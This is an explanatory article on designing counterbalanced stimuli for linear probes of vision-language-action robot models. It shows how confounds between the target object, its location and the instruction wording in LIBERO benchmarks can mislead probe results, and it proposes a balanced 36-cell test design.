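# Counterbalanced stimulus design for probing correlated variables in agentic models

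## What is a probe, and what goes wrong when two variables change together?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some variable, such as the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review, or the object a robot has to pick up. The network stays frozen. If the probe predicts the variable correctly for inputs outside its training set, the activations contain some signal that predicts the variable. But training rewards any such signal, so if two variables vary together in the inputs (called stimuli in psychology), a good score for one may come entirely from the other. Counterbalanced stimulus design is an old experimental remedy in which the experimenter arranges the stimuli so that the variables no longer vary together, then trains the probe.

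An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer and token for a given input, where a token is a small unit of that input, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Call the vector x and let it have d numbers. A linear probe for a variable with k possible values consists of a k-by-d matrix of weights W and a vector b of k offsets, and it computes

z = Wx + b,

one score for each value. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the probe's answer is the value with the highest probability. Training adjusts W and b to make the cross-entropy small, which is the average of −log p for the correct value over the training examples. Why keep the probe linear? Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the usual reason: a more powerful probe may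 work the variable out for itself from other material in the activations, and then its success says little about what the network had encoded.

A probe should be judged by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. Accuracy on the training examples is nearly worthless because activations contain many numbers and training sets contain few examples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts on an image classifier, with 100 images each, and every probe fitted its training images perfectly. Studies with little data usually use cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the whole set. Each division into a training part and a test part is called a fold. Held-out accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% for two equally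 common values.

Neuroscientists do the same thing with brain recordings and call it decoding. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) explains the method with the example of a person who looks at blue circles and red squares. Researchers train a classifier on part of the recordings and have it label the rest, and a score above 50% means that the recordings contain information that distinguishes the two conditions. But because every circle is blue and every square is red, even a perfect score would not show whether the classifier used information about colour or shape. In the paper's real experiment, twenty volunteers pressed one button for animate objects and another for inanimate ones, and the buttons swapped meaning between seven-minute blocks. Without the swap, a classifier for "animate" could have succeeded by picking up the finger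 movement.

### A robot, two objects and two places

For example, a robot arm might be at a table with a milk carton and a ketchup bottle, one on the left and one on the right. A written instruction specifies which one to pick up. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm. A VLA is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

A factor is a variable the experimenter sets, a level is one of its values, and a cell is one combination of levels across all factors. One factor here is the target object, which is the object the instruction asks for, either milk or ketchup. Another is the layout, which places milk on the left and ketchup on the right, or the reverse. Each factor has two levels, so there are four cells. The target object and layout together determine the target location, which is where the target object lies.

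Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations at some layer encode which object is the target, the milk or the ketchup. If the target's location changes together with its identity, location is a confound, because either could explain the probe's score. Counterbalancing means pairing every level of one factor equally often with every level of another. In this example, the target would be on the left as often as on the right, both when it is the milk and when it is the ketchup.

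Suppose the researcher runs 1,000 episodes (an episode is one run of the task). The target is milk in half of them and ketchup in the other half, but the researcher carelessly uses the layout with the milk on the left in four episodes out of five. Suppose also that the activations encode the target's location but not what the target is.

| Target object | Target location | Episodes | Answer of the object probe | Accuracy in the cell |
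|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | Left | 400 | Milk | 100% |
| Milk | Right | 100 | Ketchup | 0% |
| Ketchup | Left | 100 | Milk | 0% |
| Ketchup | Right | 400 | Ketchup | 100% |

The object probe scores 80%. To see why, suppose the activation is a single number, x = +1 for left and −1 for right. By symmetry, the best probe gives milk the score ax and ketchup the score −ax for some weight a. Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probability of milk given "left" matches its frequency in the data, 0.8, which happens at a ≈ 0.69. The probe has learned how often milk goes with "left" in the stimulus set, which doesn't tell us whether the network encodes milk.

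Cramér's V is one of two standard measures of the strength of the association, and the researcher can compute both from the list of stimuli before running the model. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (each variable determines the other). It is the square root of χ²/(n(m − 1)), where n is the number of episodes, m is the number of levels in the variable with fewer levels, and χ² is the sum, over the cells, of the squared difference between actual and expected counts divided by the expected count. If the variables were independent, each cell would hold 250 episodes. Each actual count differs from that by 150, so χ² = 4 × 150²/250 = 360 and V = √(360/1000) = 0.6.

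Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Naming one of two equally likely objects takes 1 bit. Knowing the location leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the object, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The probe's cross-entropy falls by the same amount during training, from 1 bit to 0.72.

An association of 0.28 bits sounds small, so it helps to look at V as well. When both factors are balanced and have two levels, a probe that can use only the confound has an accuracy of (1 + V)/2. Even V = 0.2, which is 0.03 bits, raises accuracy to 60%. With 200 held-out episodes, the standard error of a chance score is about 3.5 percentage points, so 60% would pass an ordinary significance test.

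In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found this pattern in real text. They used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts the other. Words like "nobody" and "never" tend to appear in the contradictory pairs. They trained a classifier only on pairs without such words, so that its activations should not represent negation. They then trained probes for negation on sets with different values of κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree. (The robot's κ is 0.8.) At κ = 0.5, where there is no association, the probe scored about 50%, which is the right result, but its accuracy rose as κ increased.

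A probe can use the confound even when the real variable is there to read. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a case where the concept has its own coordinates in the activation and those coordinates separate the labels perfectly, so the confound cannot improve accuracy. A probe that maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, will still put some weight on the confound if the confound lines up with the label for those examples, because this widens the margin. In one of their experiments, the activations contained the concept, and the probe scored about 94.5% when the confound and the label were not associated in the data. Adding the association raised the score further. A high score on confounded stimuli is therefore ambiguous whether or not the activations contain the variable.

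### Why the usual checks miss it

The usual first check, accuracy on a held-out set, does not detect this problem. If we randomly assign 800 of the robot's episodes to training and 200 to testing, about 160 of the test episodes will again have the milk on the left, so the rule "left means milk" works just as well there. Using more folds gives the same result. Measuring accuracy separately in each cell of the table would reveal that the probe relies on location, because its 80% accuracy is an average of 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two. This requires some episodes in the rare cells. If the milk had always been on the left, no way of splitting the data could separate object from location.

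Balancing the labels does not help either, since the robot's labels were already half milk and half ketchup. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also kept all their label sets balanced. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without a horse that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Across the 148 concepts, these second probes averaged 74% on the real task, against 81% for ordinary ones. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions in activation space, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would be identical). These results show that we cannot distinguish the two kinds of probe by their accuracy. The overlap in direction suggests, less conclusively, that the ordinary probes rely on the same scenery.

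Control tasks are the best-known safeguard, but they were designed for a different problem, which is that a probe can memorise its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On activations from ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe's higher selectivity is a good reason to prefer it.

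For the robot, the control task shuffles the object labels across all 1,000 episodes. Location no longer predicts the label, so the control probe scores about 50% and selectivity is 30 points. The confounded probe passes. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, and *E02 — Linear Probe*, a reference page on the method, sets the threshold for "genuine structure" at 0.3. With the milk on the left nine times in ten, the robot's object probe would reach 0.4. The activations do contain genuine structure, but that structure is location. The control task doesn't catch this because it tests the probe's capacity, and the fault is in the stimuli.

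(Selectivity has trouble on its home ground as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on random tags for its prompt-based probe, which would make that probe the least selective in the comparison, against the paper's other evidence. The paper responds by questioning the assumption that activations cannot carry the information in a random task.)

A researcher who suspects a particular confound can design a better control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching a hidden state will succeed. Patching here means copying the state from a model's written reasoning into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same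 position. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models.

For the robot, the equivalent is to shuffle object labels separately within the "left" and "right" episodes. Four in five "left" episodes are still labelled "milk", so the control probe also scores 80% and selectivity correctly drops to zero. But this works only for a confound that someone has identified and recorded, and it too needs both layouts in the data.

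The control can also be applied to the stimuli. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the image tokens of an object to predict whether the accompanying text refers to it. With the task text present, accuracy rises from near 50% in early layers to a peak in the middle and late layers. The same probes stay at 50% in every layer when the task text is removed or replaced with text that only describes objects. If the position or size of the objects had revealed the answer, the probes would have succeeded without the task text. The control does not show which property of the task text the probes pick up.

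### Why agents are a hard case

A variable is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's activations. The model uses the variable if changing the variable's representation changes the model's behavior. Counterbalancing can support a trustworthy claim that a variable is decodable, but showing that the model uses it requires intervening on the model.

An agent's task links what the model is told, what it sees and what it does. An experimenter who studies sentences can often change one word and leave the rest alone, but an instruction to pick up the milk makes sense only if there is milk on the table, so the instruction constrains the image. Robot datasets often strengthen this link. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Not in Control* that many such datasets repeatedly pair a scene with one target, so a robot can succeed without resolving the instruction.

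In successful episodes, target location is also correlated with the robot's movement, however evenly the experimenter has distributed milk and ketchup, because the robot reaches left when the target is on the left. A probe for where the target is may therefore be decoding where the arm is going, or where it already is. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addressed this problem for a probe that predicts the distance between the gripper and the target object. Among states with the object less than 15 cm away, gripper position explained essentially none of the variation in distance, and less than 3% of the probe's direction lay in the parts of activation space that encode gripper and target position. These results are good evidence against this particular confound, and they were available because the simulator had recorded the gripper's exact position.

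## How closely are object, location and instruction tied together in robot benchmarks?

The easiest way to get stimuli for probing a VLA is to run it on an existing benchmark and record its activations. The obvious choice is LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each, to study how robots keep learning new tasks. The benchmark has since become a standard test for VLAs. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

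In the milk-and-ketchup example, the target's identity and its location went together in 80% of episodes. In LIBERO the ties are mostly perfect.

### What varies in each suite

A LIBERO task has an instruction, a file that lists the objects and their starting regions, and a goal condition that the simulator checks. The VLA paper *CogACT2* (2026) still describes the standard evaluation as four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each suite has ten tasks.

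All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal use the same scene, with the same objects in the same places. Only the goal changes, for example from turning on the stove to putting the bowl on the stove. The first camera image is almost the same in every task, so the robot can tell what to do only from the instruction.

In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a grocery item in a basket while other groceries stand on the table as distractors. Each task has a different target item, and *TGRPO* (2025) lists the instructions, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that each task pairs its target with its own arrangement of distractors. A model trained on the demonstrations could therefore tell from the first image which item to pick up, even though *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the suite as varying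 the objects "under fixed layouts", which suggests otherwise.

In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot must put a black bowl on a plate. The scene also contains a second, identical bowl, and the tasks differ in where the target bowl starts. *AxisGuide* (2026) marks a typical region for each of the ten tasks. LIBERO-Long has multi-stage tasks that mix changes of object, layout and goal.

| Suite | Target object | Target location | First image |
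|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Depends on the task | Fixed for each object | Nearly the same in every task |
| LIBERO-Object | Different in every task | One of two places | Different in every task |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Always the black bowl | Depends on the task | Different in every task |

None of these three suites lets a researcher decode the target object and the target location separately. LIBERO-Spatial has only one target object, so an object probe has no different objects to distinguish. In LIBERO-Goal, the model needs the instruction, but the objects never change places. A probe that distinguishes "bowl" episodes from "stove" episodes may be reading the object, its place or a word in the instruction, because the suite contains no episodes in which these vary independently.

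### The saved initial states

LIBERO-Object also varies the target's position less than its task files allow. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared the starting regions in those files with the fifty initial states that LIBERO saves for each task. The files let the target start anywhere in a 5 cm square, but the saved positions span at most 1.9 cm, and in six of the ten tasks the target starts at the same point in all fifty states. The suite has only two target positions, about 22 cm apart, with five of the ten groceries at each. The other three suites use their full regions, though these are only 2 to 5 cm wide on average.

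This makes the confound lopsided. Each grocery has only one place, so a location probe could score 100% from the object alone. Five groceries share each place, so an object probe limited to location would score 20%, against a chance level of 10%. It could still reach 100% if it could also use the distractors. Running more episodes doesn't help, because the soup is in the same place in every episode of the soup task.

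Allada and colleagues tested whether a robot could succeed just by memorising these positions. They built a controller that gets no image or instruction. It uses the task's number to look up the average saved positions of the target and the basket, then moves to them. On the alphabet soup task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When they drew the soup's position from the full 5 cm square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. It succeeded in all 30 when they gave it the true position, so the new states were not simply harder.

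That experiment covers one task and does not show that any trained VLA works this way. Jiang, Tan and colleagues redrew LIBERO's initial states with the benchmark's own generator, and the success rates of three trained policies changed by less than a percentage point. This is evidence against exact memorisation, provided the redraw did spread out the LIBERO-Object targets. Whether or not the policies memorise, the recordings lack the variation in location that the probe needs.

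### What the models do without the instruction

If the layout already identifies the task, a model may not need the instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested this by giving VLAs an empty instruction. The table shows success with the correct instruction and then with the empty one.

| Model | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
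| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8% → 12.0% | 99.2% → 96.0% | 92.4% → 58.0% |
| π0.5 | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% → 10.0% | 100.0% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 70.0% | |

OpenVLA-OFT performs almost as well without the instruction on LIBERO-Object but fails almost completely without it on LIBERO-Goal. The other models also lose the most on LIBERO-Goal, but their losses on LIBERO-Object vary widely. A fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to zero on LIBERO-Object. So a model can depend on an instruction even when it is redundant, and a result about one VLA's use of language may not hold for another.

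The scores also depend on the experimental setup. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Their scores for OpenVLA-OFT closely match Grant and colleagues' on LIBERO-Goal (10.0%) and LIBERO-Object (98.2%), but differ on LIBERO-Spatial (83.2%). Their score for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object (56.6%) also differs. Grant and colleagues started all π0.5 episodes for a given task from the same initial state, which may explain part of the gap.

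The 96% matters for anyone probing OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, because a model that completes the task without an instruction must be getting the target, or at least the right movement, from the image. An object probe could succeed by reading the same visual information, so its score wouldn't show whether the model had understood the word "ketchup". As with the vision-language probes, removing the text is an easy check. If the same probe still succeeds with an empty instruction, the layout is enough to explain the score. The original activations could still encode the instruction, since a model can encode something it doesn't use.

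### What the models do with the wrong instruction

A model might fail on an empty instruction because the input is unusual, for reasons unrelated to the task. Xie and Alanwar therefore started episodes from the initial state of task A and gave the robot a normal instruction for task B, choosing only tasks that were possible in that scene. They also degraded the instruction in steps: a paraphrase, 30% of the words deleted, content words only, random letters, and an empty string. The simulator checked the goal conditions of all the tasks, so they could record which one the robot had completed. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, including runs with matching instructions.

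On LIBERO-Goal, the model completed the instructed task in 97% of the swapped episodes, both with the original sentence and with a paraphrase. This fell to 74% with content words only and to 67% with words deleted. With random letters or an empty string, it fell to 10 to 13%. In those cases the model carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that happened to be the instructed task.

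When instructions were swapped on LIBERO-Object, the model completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of episodes and the task that belonged to the layout in 97 to 100%, even when the instruction clearly named another object on the table. A single OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites followed swapped instructions in 98% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object, so separate training doesn't explain the contrast.

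Differences between the suites complicate this comparison. All LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so a swapped instruction there gives the model a combination very close to its training data. On LIBERO-Object, the model is told to fetch the ketchup in a layout where it has only fetched something else in training. If it fails, it may be ignoring the instruction, or it may be unable to carry it out in that layout. Inability can't fully explain OpenVLA-OFT's failures, because that model also succeeds with no instruction, but it could matter for π0.5. In 5,400 episodes under the same protocol, π0.5 followed 97% of swapped instructions on Goal. On Object, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the layout's own task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

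Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark tests the same failure more broadly. Its 50 tasks use LIBERO layouts with new but feasible instructions. Some instructions name objects that were only background during training, and others name objects the model never saw in fine-tuning. Besides success, they measured how often the gripper touched the named object, so a robot that chose correctly but failed to grasp the object still got credit.

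OpenVLA-OFT touched the right object in 4.7% of episodes, completed the instructed task in 0.4%, and completed the old training task for that layout in 78.6%. For π0.5 the figures were 30.8%, 13.2% and 60.9%. When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from one set of scenes, the share of episodes in which the robot touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over three models. This is consistent with the familiar target drawing the robot away, although removing an object also leaves fewer wrong choices.

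These experiments show that the label "target object" is ambiguous. In ordinary LIBERO episodes, the object named in the instruction is also the one the model has learned to pick up in that layout, so a probe trained on these episodes could be decoding either. Researchers can separate the two by swapping the instruction and checking whether the probe's output matches the newly named object or the one the model learned to pick up.

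LIBERO-Object allows five swaps per layout, which together with the original instruction cover 60 of the 100 possible pairs of layout and instruction. Keeping only the successful episodes would be a mistake, because OpenVLA-OFT would have almost none left. For π0.5, the remaining 28% would be the episodes in which the arm moved towards the instructed object, which would bring back the confound between target and movement. Using activations from the first time step, before the arm moves, avoids most of this confound.

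### The instruction as a task number

A model can succeed on LIBERO-Goal by distinguishing ten instructions without understanding them. Jiang, Tan and colleagues trained a small model, with about 90 million parameters and no language component, that received a learned vector for the task's number instead of the written instruction. It scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100.0% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long, close to the best published results on the first three. Liu and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2023, when embeddings of the task descriptions worked no better than embeddings of task numbers.

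A probe that identifies which of ten LIBERO instructions a model received may therefore be detecting something like a task number. It could score 100% even if the model had no representation of "bowl" shared across instructions.

The suites also don't separate wording from the goal, since each task normally has one fixed sentence. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, separated the two on another benchmark. They tested three world-action models, which predict future camera images along with actions, by describing the same goal in different ways from identical starting states. In one scene, the goal was to place a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box. The robots succeeded in 20 of 24 runs when the instruction described the mustard as right of the box, but in only 2 of 24 when it described the box as left of the mustard. Across all goals, the difference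 was 12.2 percentage points. If every target in a stimulus set has its own sentence, a probe for the goal can succeed by picking up features of the wording, which evidently affect the models' behavior.

### Loosening the tie during training

All the tests so far changed the input to models already trained on tightly arranged scenes. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, also changed the training data. They put five household objects on a simulated table and asked the robot to grasp one. At the first level, each object started in a small region, similar to those in LIBERO. They enlarged the regions in steps until objects could start anywhere on the table, and trained SmolVLA at each level.

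| Starting region | Grasped the target | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Whole table (35 × 50 cm) | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the model learns to grasp but fails to connect the instruction to the object. The results support this only in part. At the middle levels, the robot nearly always got close to the target but often failed to grasp anything, which looks like an aiming problem. At the whole-table level, it seldom grasped any object, so both abilities had suffered. Increasing the training set to 100,000 demonstrations did not solve the problem for SmolVLA at that level.

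The second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the regions small. Each object appeared in three of the five regions during training. Training therefore covered every object and every region, but not every pairing. On the pairings from training, the model grasped the target in 44% of episodes and ended near it in 100%. On the missing pairings, those rates fell to 0% and 2%, although the model still grasped some object in 31% of episodes.

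This complicates adding the missing combinations to a stimulus set, because the new episodes may be exactly those in which the model no longer moves to the right place. If an object probe fails there, the probe may have relied on location, or the model's processing may break down on unfamiliar pairings. Evaluating the probe separately on familiar and unfamiliar pairings at least shows where the failure occurs.

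### Two kinds of tie

Object, location and instruction can be tied together in the training data, which affects what the model learns. If every demonstration with a certain layout ends with the ketchup in the basket, the model can learn to put it there from the layout alone, without using the instruction. The variables can also be tied together in the probing stimuli, which affects the probe's results even if the model has learned to represent every variable separately. Recordings from standard LIBERO episodes have both problems when the model was also trained on LIBERO.

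The training data alone do not determine which cue a model learns to use. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every LIBERO-Goal training image, with one colour for each task, and fine-tuned OpenVLA, a VLA, on those images. The model could have identified every task from the colour and ignored the instruction. But when the two conflicted, it followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that matched the square in only 7 to 8% of episodes. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to pretraining, because the pretrained model could already use the instruction to fit the data and did not have to learn the colours. A perfect correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to question what a model has learned, but the model still has to be tested.

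A new stimulus set can separate object, location and instruction in the test episodes, but not in the data the model was trained on. Existing extensions of LIBERO offer some material for such a set. LIBERO-Pro, as *CogACT2* describes it, moves the objects in one condition and changes the target in another. A researcher could also put each grocery in each place, with an instruction for each. An object probe on those episodes could no longer succeed by reading the current location. If the probe failed, that would be evidence about this trained model, but another model with the same architecture and more varied training might well encode the object.

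Even successful counterbalancing would leave a subtler problem. Grant and colleagues remark that an object and its location during training co-vary in every feature a model learns. Suppose the milk was always on the left during training. The new stimuli place it on the left and right equally often, but its training location is still the left. A feature that appears to represent milk could instead represent the place where the model reached for milk in training, and no rearrangement of the test scenes can separate the two, because the model's training history stays the same.

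LIBERO-Object partly avoids this problem because five groceries share each training position. If a probe can distinguish those five in rearranged scenes, it cannot be relying only on their training positions. However, their training layouts still differed in the distractors. Removing the correlation completely requires training a model on data in which the objects change places.

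## What does it take to vary object, location and instruction independently?

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large VLA, but anyone who runs one can choose the test episodes. To work out which episodes a probe needs, it helps to write each activation as a sum, as statisticians do for factorial experiments:

x = μ + a_i + b_j + c_k + interactions + ε

Here i is the target object, j is the target location and k is the instruction. The vector μ is the average activation over all cells. The part a_i goes with object i wherever it lies, b_j with location j, and c_k with instruction k. An interaction is a part that belongs to a particular combination, such as milk on the left, and ε is noise, the variation between episodes in the same cell. The parts for each factor sum to zero over its levels because μ already contains what they have in common. The interactions sum to zero over each of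 their factors. The formula doesn't assume that the network adds these parts together, since any table of cell averages fits it if the interactions can be as large as they need to be.

### What an average contains

If the researcher can set all three factors freely, they can run a full factorial design, which contains every combination of levels equally often. The activations are then averaged over all the cells with milk as the target. Every combination of location and instruction appears equally often in that average, so the location, instruction and interaction parts cancel. This leaves μ + a_milk, plus noise that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. Subtracting μ estimates a_milk, the part that goes with milk.

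*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* uses this calculation on pictures of coloured shapes. To get a vector for "red", it averages the image activations of all red objects and subtracts the average over all objects. The result isolates colour only if each of the six shapes is equally common among the red objects.

Now go back to the robot with the lopsided layouts, where the milk was on the left in 80% of the episodes that asked for it and the ketchup was on the right in 80% of its own. The two averages are

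milk: μ + a_milk + 0.8 b_left + 0.2 b_right

ketchup: μ + a_ketchup + 0.2 b_left + 0.8 b_right

and their difference is

(a_milk − a_ketchup) + 0.6 (b_left − b_right).

The difference between the two objects' averages contains 0.6 of the difference between the two locations, and 0.6 is also the Cramér's V of that stimulus set. The interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels. A model that steers an arm probably represents left and right very differently, so the location term could easily be larger than the object term. Running more episodes reduces the noise but doesn't change the 0.6.

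The same model can measure how far two factors overlap. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues split a VLA's instruction activations into twelve components. For each component they computed R², the share of its variation that a set of labels explains, using the scene labels, the target labels, and both together. The target's unique share is R²(both) − R²(scene), and the overlap is R²(scene) + R²(target) − R²(both). Their real-robot set contains all 36 combinations of six scenes and six targets, so the overlap must be zero. Their LIBERO-Object set has only the 60 combinations that the suite allows. Each scene therefore rules out four of the ten targets, and some of the variation can't be attributed to scene or target alone. After fine-tuning on robot data, the scene's unique share rose and the target's fell in all twelve components, at every layer analysed from the second on.

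### The target location is not a free choice

In a robot's scene, an experimenter can't vary layout, target object and target location independently, because the first two determine the third. Three objects in three places allow six layouts, and with three possible targets that makes 18 combinations, instead of the 54 there would be if all three factors were independent.

ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6*, a robotics club's study of the NVIDIA VLA of that name, uses this set in a simulator with a bottle, a can of Coke and an orange. In its table of layouts and targets, the bottle, can and orange each lie on the left in two layouts, in the middle in two and on the right in two. Each target object is therefore paired equally often with each target location across the six layouts, even though the experimenter never sets the location directly. If one layout is missing, each object appears in one of the places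 only once, so the design is no longer balanced.

Varying only the layout or only the instruction leaves some explanations indistinguishable. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six VLAs on LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one condition they swapped the target with another object and kept the instruction. In the other they kept the scene and asked for a different object in it. The table shows where the arm should go, depending on what guides it.

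| What guides the arm | Target moved, same instruction | Same scene, another object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The target's training place | The old target's place |
| A place remembered for each instruction | The target's training place | The new target's training place |
| The object's current position | The moved target | The new target, where it now lies |

When the target moved, five of the six models went almost exclusively to where it had been in training, which is consistent with both of the first two rows. The two rows could be distinguished by changing the request instead. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the old target's place, while π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had been in training. π0.5 also did this in most episodes, although it had reached the target in 42 of 200 episodes when the target was moved.

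A location probe might also decode the training place, if the model represents that place when it processes the instruction. The six-layout set controls for this because each object lies away from its training place in four of the six layouts. A probe that decoded only the training place would therefore get the current target location right a third of the time, which is chance.

### The object's name is a confound

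Six layouts separate the target object from its location but not from the wording of the instruction. ETHRC's *Experiment 2.2*, the technical write-up of the same study, has one prompt for each target object, so "the target is the bottle" and "the model received the bottle prompt" are true in exactly the same episodes, however many layouts are used. The difference between the bottle average and the can average therefore includes the whole difference between their instruction parts. ETHRC lists running the same recorded states with other prompts as a next step.

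In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a probe could score almost perfectly just by detecting the target's name in the instruction. All the instructions follow one template, "pick up the … and place it in the basket", and only the object's name changes. The probe receives the average activation over the instruction's tokens, including those of the name. It identified the target almost perfectly both before and after the model was fine-tuned to control the robot, but searching the instruction for the object's name would work as well. The score supports their conclusion that fine-tuning has not erased the target's identity from the model. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model has connected the name with an object on the table.

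Probing deeper layers does not reliably prevent an object probe from reading the object's name from the instruction. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the exact token from language-model activations. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered. They had to choose from the whole vocabulary, but an object probe has to distinguish only three or ten names, so it could probably still succeed where they struggled. Restricting the probe to image tokens doesn't rule out the problem either. Zhang and colleagues explain that image tokens in π0.5 attend to the instruction, so the name can reach them too.

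### A design with 36 cells

To vary the target object independently of the instruction, some instructions have to identify the target without naming it. The following design is a constructed example, not a published experiment. A can, a bottle and an orange appear in all six layouts. Each layout is paired with three instructions that name the object ("pick up the can") and three that name the place ("pick up the object on the left"), which makes 36 cells. The table shows the target's location when the instruction names the object, and the target object when the instruction names the place.

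| Layout, left to right | "the can" | "the bottle" | "the orange" | "on the left" | "in the middle" | "on the right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, bottle, orange | Left | Middle | Right | Can | Bottle | Orange |
| Can, orange, bottle | Left | Right | Middle | Can | Orange | Bottle |
| Bottle, can, orange | Middle | Left | Right | Bottle | Can | Orange |
| Bottle, orange, can | Right | Left | Middle | Bottle | Orange | Can |
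| Orange, can, bottle | Middle | Right | Left | Orange | Can | Bottle |
| Orange, bottle, can | Right | Middle | Left | Orange | Bottle | Can |

Training one object probe on all 36 cells is unsafe, even though each of the 18 combinations of target object, target location and instruction type occurs in exactly two cells. A probe that reads only the wording would be right in all 18 name cells and a third of the 18 place cells, or 67% overall, against a chance level of 33%. Pooling also affects the averages, because the difference between the can average and the bottle average over all 36 cells includes half of the difference between the words "can" and "bottle". It includes all of that word difference if computed from the name cells alone, and none if computed from the place cells alone.

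The remedy is to train the object probe on the name cells and test it on the place cells. If the probe has learned only the names, its answer in the place cells can depend only on which of the three place instructions the model received. "On the left" goes with the can in two layouts, the bottle in two and the orange in two, so any fixed answer is right in two cells out of six. The same is true of the other two instructions, so the probe scores exactly one third. A probe that reads only the layout also scores one third, because each layout appears with all three targets. A probe can do reliably better only if the activations already encode which object is in the place the instruction specifies.

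The reverse test works for location. Train the probe on place instructions and test it on name instructions, where the word "left" never occurs.

Place instructions differ from name instructions in length and vocabulary, which shifts every activation by roughly the same vector. This shift can push all the probe's answers towards one object, so that its accuracy is only a third even though the activations encode the object. Subtracting the average for each instruction type from the activations of that type removes the shift. Because each half of the design is balanced, the subtraction removes no information about the target.

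Testing on unfamiliar layouts is sensible, but leaving out one layout at a time unbalances the training set. If the layout can–bottle–orange is left out, the can is the target on the left in only one of the remaining layouts, while the bottle and the orange are each the target there in two. A probe that detects only location will then never answer "can" for a target on the left. Since "can" is the correct answer in the missing layout, the probe scores 0% instead of the 33% expected by chance. This makes the test conservative, but a score near chance can then hide a mixture of object and location information. Splitting the layouts into two sets of three, so that each object appears in each place once per set, keeps both sets balanced.

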